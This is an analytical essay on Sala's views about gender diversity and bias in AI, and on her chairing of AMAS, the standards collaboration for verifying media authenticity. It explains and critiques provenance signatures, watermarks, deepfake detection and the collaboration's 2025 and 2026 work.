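The main objection to Sala's argument is that more diverse teams do not by themselves remove bias from a model. If the bias comes from decades of text by millions of people, as Wickramanayake says, then the shortage of women in AI did not create it, and a team of women who train a model on the same text in the same way will get much the same result.

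Sala could reply that, besides training the model, a team chooses the data, decides which failures to test for and judges whether the model is ready to release. People who have experienced a problem may be more likely to look for it. In 2020, for example, the researcher Abeba Birhane helped to uncover racist and misogynistic terms in an MIT image library that developers had used to train AI, according to Silicon Republic. The library's creators could have run the same check, but nobody had required them to.

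This reply is plausible, but one case cannot show how much a team's composition matters. A proper test would compare models built by teams that had the same data, budget and instructions but different shares of women. Researchers could try this with small models, but large ones are too expensive. They could also give different teams the same finished model and count how many biased results each team finds.

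Sala wants better data and rules as well as changes in hiring. Data2X's *Gender Data and Equitable AI* (2025) makes similar but more specific proposals. It recommends that funders pay for well-documented datasets on gender and that governments require audits of algorithms. Someone auditing hiring software, for instance, could submit the same application twice, changing only the name from a man's to a woman's, and compare the scores. Repeating this over thousands of applications would show whether the software favours men, whoever built it.

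Only 51% of marketers have people test AI-generated advertising before releasing it, according to research UN Women cites in its 2026 appeal. A more diverse marketing team would not help much if nobody on it reviewed the images.

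## How does she propose to deal with deepfakes?

Sala wants companies and governments to agree on technical standards that let anyone check where a picture, video or recording came from and whether someone has changed it. In 2026 she said that laws on deepfakes should also promote media literacy, the skill of judging what one sees and hears. She makes this case mainly as chair of the AI and Multimedia Authenticity Standards Collaboration (AMAS).

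### How AMAS began

AMAS grew out of a workshop on deepfakes and watermarking that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, held on 31 May 2024 during its AI for Good summit. Sala moderated the closing session, whose speakers came from ITU, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a German research institute and three technology companies. According to the workshop report, ITU's *Detecting deepfakes and generative AI*, they agreed at the end to set up a collaboration, which the organisers announced at the same summit.

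ISO, IEC and ITU lead AMAS. The other participants include Adobe, Microsoft, the Chinese state research institute CAICT and the human rights organisation Witness. Shutterstock also takes part, and has an interest in the outcome because it sells content whose origin it can trace.

AMAS maps existing standards and coordinates the people who write them, but does not write any itself. ISO, IEC, ITU, the engineers' association IEEE and industry groups write the standards. The most important industry group is the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose steering committee includes Adobe, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

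AMAS has three areas of work. The technical group looks for gaps in the existing standards, the communication group tells governments and the media about them, and the policy group discusses with governments how laws could use them. Sala has five vice-chairs, according to ITU's *AI and Multimedia authenticity standards collaboration*. Two of them run the technical group: Leonard Rosenthol of Adobe and Touradj Ebrahimi, a professor in Lausanne who heads the committee behind the JPEG image format.

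Sala presents AMAS's work at events and in articles for ITU. But she is not a named author of the group's 2025 papers, so they show what AMAS recommends under her leadership rather than her own technical views.

### Three ways to check a picture

The first technique is a signed provenance record, which lists where a file came from and how it has changed. C2PA calls its version Content Credentials. When someone saves a picture, software computes a hash, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes. It then signs the hash and the record with a private key that only the signer holds. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if somebody altered the picture or the record after signing.

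A watermark is a signal in the picture itself that software can read but people cannot see. *Building Trust in Multimedia Authenticity Through International Standards* (Buttle and Parokkil, 2025) distinguishes two types. Fragile watermarks break when someone edits the picture, which reveals the tampering. Robust ones are meant to survive compression and resizing.

Detection software works without the cooperation of whoever made the picture. It looks for traces that AI tools leave and estimates how likely the picture is to be fake.

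Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a camera that signs each file and records the time. The photographer crops the picture in an editing program, which adds the crop to the record, signs the new version and inserts a robust watermark. The photographer then posts the picture on a platform that compresses it and strips the attached data, including the record. A reader downloads this copy and wants to know whether it is genuine.

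| Technique | What the reader can still learn from the copy |
|---|---|
| Signed record | Nothing, because the platform removed it. The photographer's own file would still pass the check. |
| Watermark | An identifier, if the signal survived compression. This can lead to a stored copy of the record. |
| Detection | An estimate of whether AI made or altered the picture, but not who took it or when. |

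The techniques therefore work better together. Buttle and Parokkil describe "Durable Content Credentials", which combine the signed record with a watermark and a fingerprint. A fingerprint is a code computed from how the picture looks, so compression barely changes it, while a hash would change completely. If the watermark fails, the reader's software can recover the record by searching a database for a matching fingerprint.

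Even then, the signature covers the file the photographer published, not the compressed copy, so the reader would have to compare the two pictures to check that nobody had changed anything in between.

### A map of standards and a guide for governments

AMAS launched its first two papers in Geneva on 11 July 2025, according to the press release in EEJournal's *AI and Multimedia Authenticity Standards Collaboration launches two papers* (2025). The technical paper, which also exists in a bilingual edition, the Japanese Standards Association's *Technical Report on AI and Multimedia Authenticity Standards*, lists 34 standards and similar documents. It sorts most of them into five groups: provenance, trust and authenticity, identifiers for media files, declarations of rights, and watermarks. (In ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact*, the numbers are "over 35" standards and six categories, but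 only five have names. The sixth is presumably the paper's column for "other".)

One of the standards is JPEG Trust, from Ebrahimi's committee. It puts "trust indicators" into an image file, such as where the image came from and how it was changed, and lets each user decide which matter. A newspaper could require a camera signature and a named photographer, while a social media app might only check whether AI made the picture. The committee published the first part, the core framework, in 2025. At the time of the paper, it was still writing the second, a catalogue of ready-made profiles for uses such as broadcasting, and had only begun the third, on watermarks.

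Like JPEG Trust, many of the 34 entries were unfinished. While 22 were published, 12 were still in progress or had barely started, including ISO's own version of Content Credentials.

The paper is useful as a directory but weak as an analysis. Sala wrote that it "reveals where the gaps are", yet its conclusion lists no missing standards. It recommends making overlapping standards compatible, exploring new watermarks for AI-generated media, and running pilot projects. The summaries are often too vague to help anyone choose a standard. Eight of them, including those for a watermarking guideline and a method of testing watermarks, end with the same sentence about content being "easily identified and retrieved". One entry is a 2012 review of watermarks for medical images, not a standard.

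Only one entry on the list is devoted to detection, an ITU draft on how to assess services that detect fake video. The paper does not point out that the list has no equivalent for fake audio, even though criminals already use cloned voices for fraud.

Cindy Parokkil, who leads AI policy at ISO, and Carol Buttle, an adviser to governments, wrote the policy paper. According to ITU, it followed a study of rules and practices in 60 countries. Buttle and Parokkil organise their advice under prevention, detection and response. Prevention includes labels, watermarks, provenance records and public education. Response includes penalties for breaking the rules and a way for people to dispute decisions about their content.

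They identify two main gaps. Countries have different laws and very different abilities to enforce them, and there is no globally accepted way to verify who someone is online. A reader may therefore learn little from a valid signature by an unknown person in another country.

They mainly recommend that governments build their rules on international standards and consider a certification scheme for tools that authenticate media. An independent body could then test, for example, whether a watermark survives compression, so that nobody has to take the seller's word for it. They advise companies to sign and timestamp their content and appoint someone to follow changes in the standards. The paper also has checklists for regulators and technology companies, some meant for elections and natural disasters. Much of this advice is sensible but basic, such as checking when a suspicious account was created.

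### Sala's case for common standards

When the papers appeared, Sala wrote that false information spreads faster than regulators can respond and that "no single organization can tackle this challenge alone" (Sala, in *Standards and policy considerations for multimedia authenticity*). She thinks common standards would let different companies' tools work together, help inventors sell their products abroad and give governments a shared basis for their laws. She also wants countries at every stage of development to influence the technical decisions.

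The flood picture shows why compatibility matters. If the camera maker, the editing program and the platform each had a private system, the reader would need three tools to check the picture, and its record might not survive the move from one system to the next. Laws need to be compatible too, because a company that has to label AI-generated video differently in every country might do it badly, or only where the penalties are high.

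Standards have helped with this in other fields. Buttle and Parokkil cite an ISO standard for managing the risks of medical devices, which the United States, Europe and Japan have adopted. The comparison is limited because a regulator can keep an unsafe device off the market, while people who make deepfakes to deceive have no reason to follow a standard and do not need approval to publish.

Sala's 2026 articles focus more on the people who see the content. In *Building trust in AI-generated media*, she argues that neither detection tools nor regulation can solve the problem alone, and that media literacy should be a "formal cornerstone" of deepfake laws. She prefers this to relying only on enforcement and removal because it also protects freedom of expression. The policy paper had already recommended public education in 2025, but her own article that year did not mention it. She also announced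 an updated technical paper and a new policy paper comparing generative AI laws in different regions.

The other 2026 article presents three projects by young researchers working with AMAS (Sala, in *From deepfakes to digital trust*). One, STOP&SCAN, teaches people to pause, check a message's source and content, compare it with other information, and reflect before they act. With another, Amito, anyone can forward a suspicious picture or video to a tool on WhatsApp and Telegram. The tool checks the provenance record, signs of manipulation and public information, then explains the evidence and its uncertainties in plain language instead of just answering "real" or "fake".

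The third project is an interactive map of the laws that apply to AI-generated content in each country. Its developers hope to turn it into a "compliance passport", a machine-readable record based on C2PA's standard that would stay with a file as it crosses borders. Sala's reason for the project is that people can share content across borders with a click, but each country's laws apply only within its own.

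These projects are more practical than the 2025 papers, and Amito in particular deals with a real problem, since few people will install special software to check a video from a relative. But Sala gives no error rates for Amito and no evidence that STOP&SCAN improves people's judgement. A platform could remove the passport, as it could other attached data. And if two countries' laws conflict, the passport can only report the conflict, not resolve it.

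### What the techniques cannot do

A valid provenance record shows which key signed a file and what changes the software recorded. It does not prove that the picture is truthful, because a camera will also sign a photograph of a staged scene. The record can still help with a common kind of deception, a genuine picture with a false caption. If somebody presents an old photograph of a flood as this morning's, a reader who can see the signed date will know that the photograph is older.

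A more serious problem is that a forger can leave the record out. As long as many genuine pictures also lack one, a missing record doesn't prove that a picture is fake. Such records would have done little for the journalist Sala described in Dublin, whose family saw fake content of her. Signatures are more useful where the recipient can insist on them. Buttle and Parokkil mention a finance employee who sent millions of dollars to fraudsters after seeing a deepfake video. A company could refuse to act on any video instruction without a verified signature, but a family is unlikely to do the same.

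Watermarks share part of this weakness, since they reveal AI-generated content only if the generator's developer put them in. Editing can also weaken them, deliberately or accidentally. Detection is the only one of the three techniques that works on content from someone who refuses to cooperate, but it makes mistakes, which matter most when fakes are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pictures are fake, and a detector catches 90% of the fakes but also flags 5% of the genuine pictures. It would flag 90 fakes and 495 genuine pictures, so about 85% of its warnings would be wrong. Buttle and Parokkil add that detection leads to a "back and forth war" with people who try to evade it.

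AMAS proposes combining the techniques, as in the durable credentials, and adding education and law. This works well against accidental losses, such as when a platform compresses a file, because a watermark or fingerprint may survive when the record does not. It is less convincing against a determined forger, who may leave no record or watermark to recover, so identifying the fake again depends on the detector and the viewer. Buttle and Parokkil also warn that people may become "cynical of everything, including the truth", and an education campaign that only teaches suspicion could make that worse.

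Signing can also endanger people. Someone who films police violence may want viewers to believe the video without the police finding out who made it. The technical paper points to identity standards that aim to protect privacy, and Buttle and Parokkil want signatures to verify content without exposing users. A record can leave out the name, but Sala's own research on graphs started from the fact that removing names is not enough to make data anonymous. Here, the time, place and camera may together identify the person. A safer system would let people remove these details too, or let an organisation they trust sign for them, although viewers would then also have to trust that organisation.

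Much of the plan also depends on the platforms. The 2024 workshop concluded that content credentials must work "everywhere – across all devices and platforms", according to ITU, but AMAS cannot require any platform to keep the credentials or show them to users. Encouragingly, Google and Meta help to run C2PA as committee members, but this does not oblige them to display the records. Regulators have more power. Britain's Ofcom has compared the strengths and weaknesses of watermarks, provenance records and AI labels and will use the results when it supervises online services, according to Biometric Update's *UN initiative unites standards bodies to tackle global deepfake threat*.

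Neither the technical paper nor Sala's three articles give the number of platforms that keep or show the records. AMAS could find out fairly easily by posting the same signed picture on every large platform, downloading it and checking what was left of the records.
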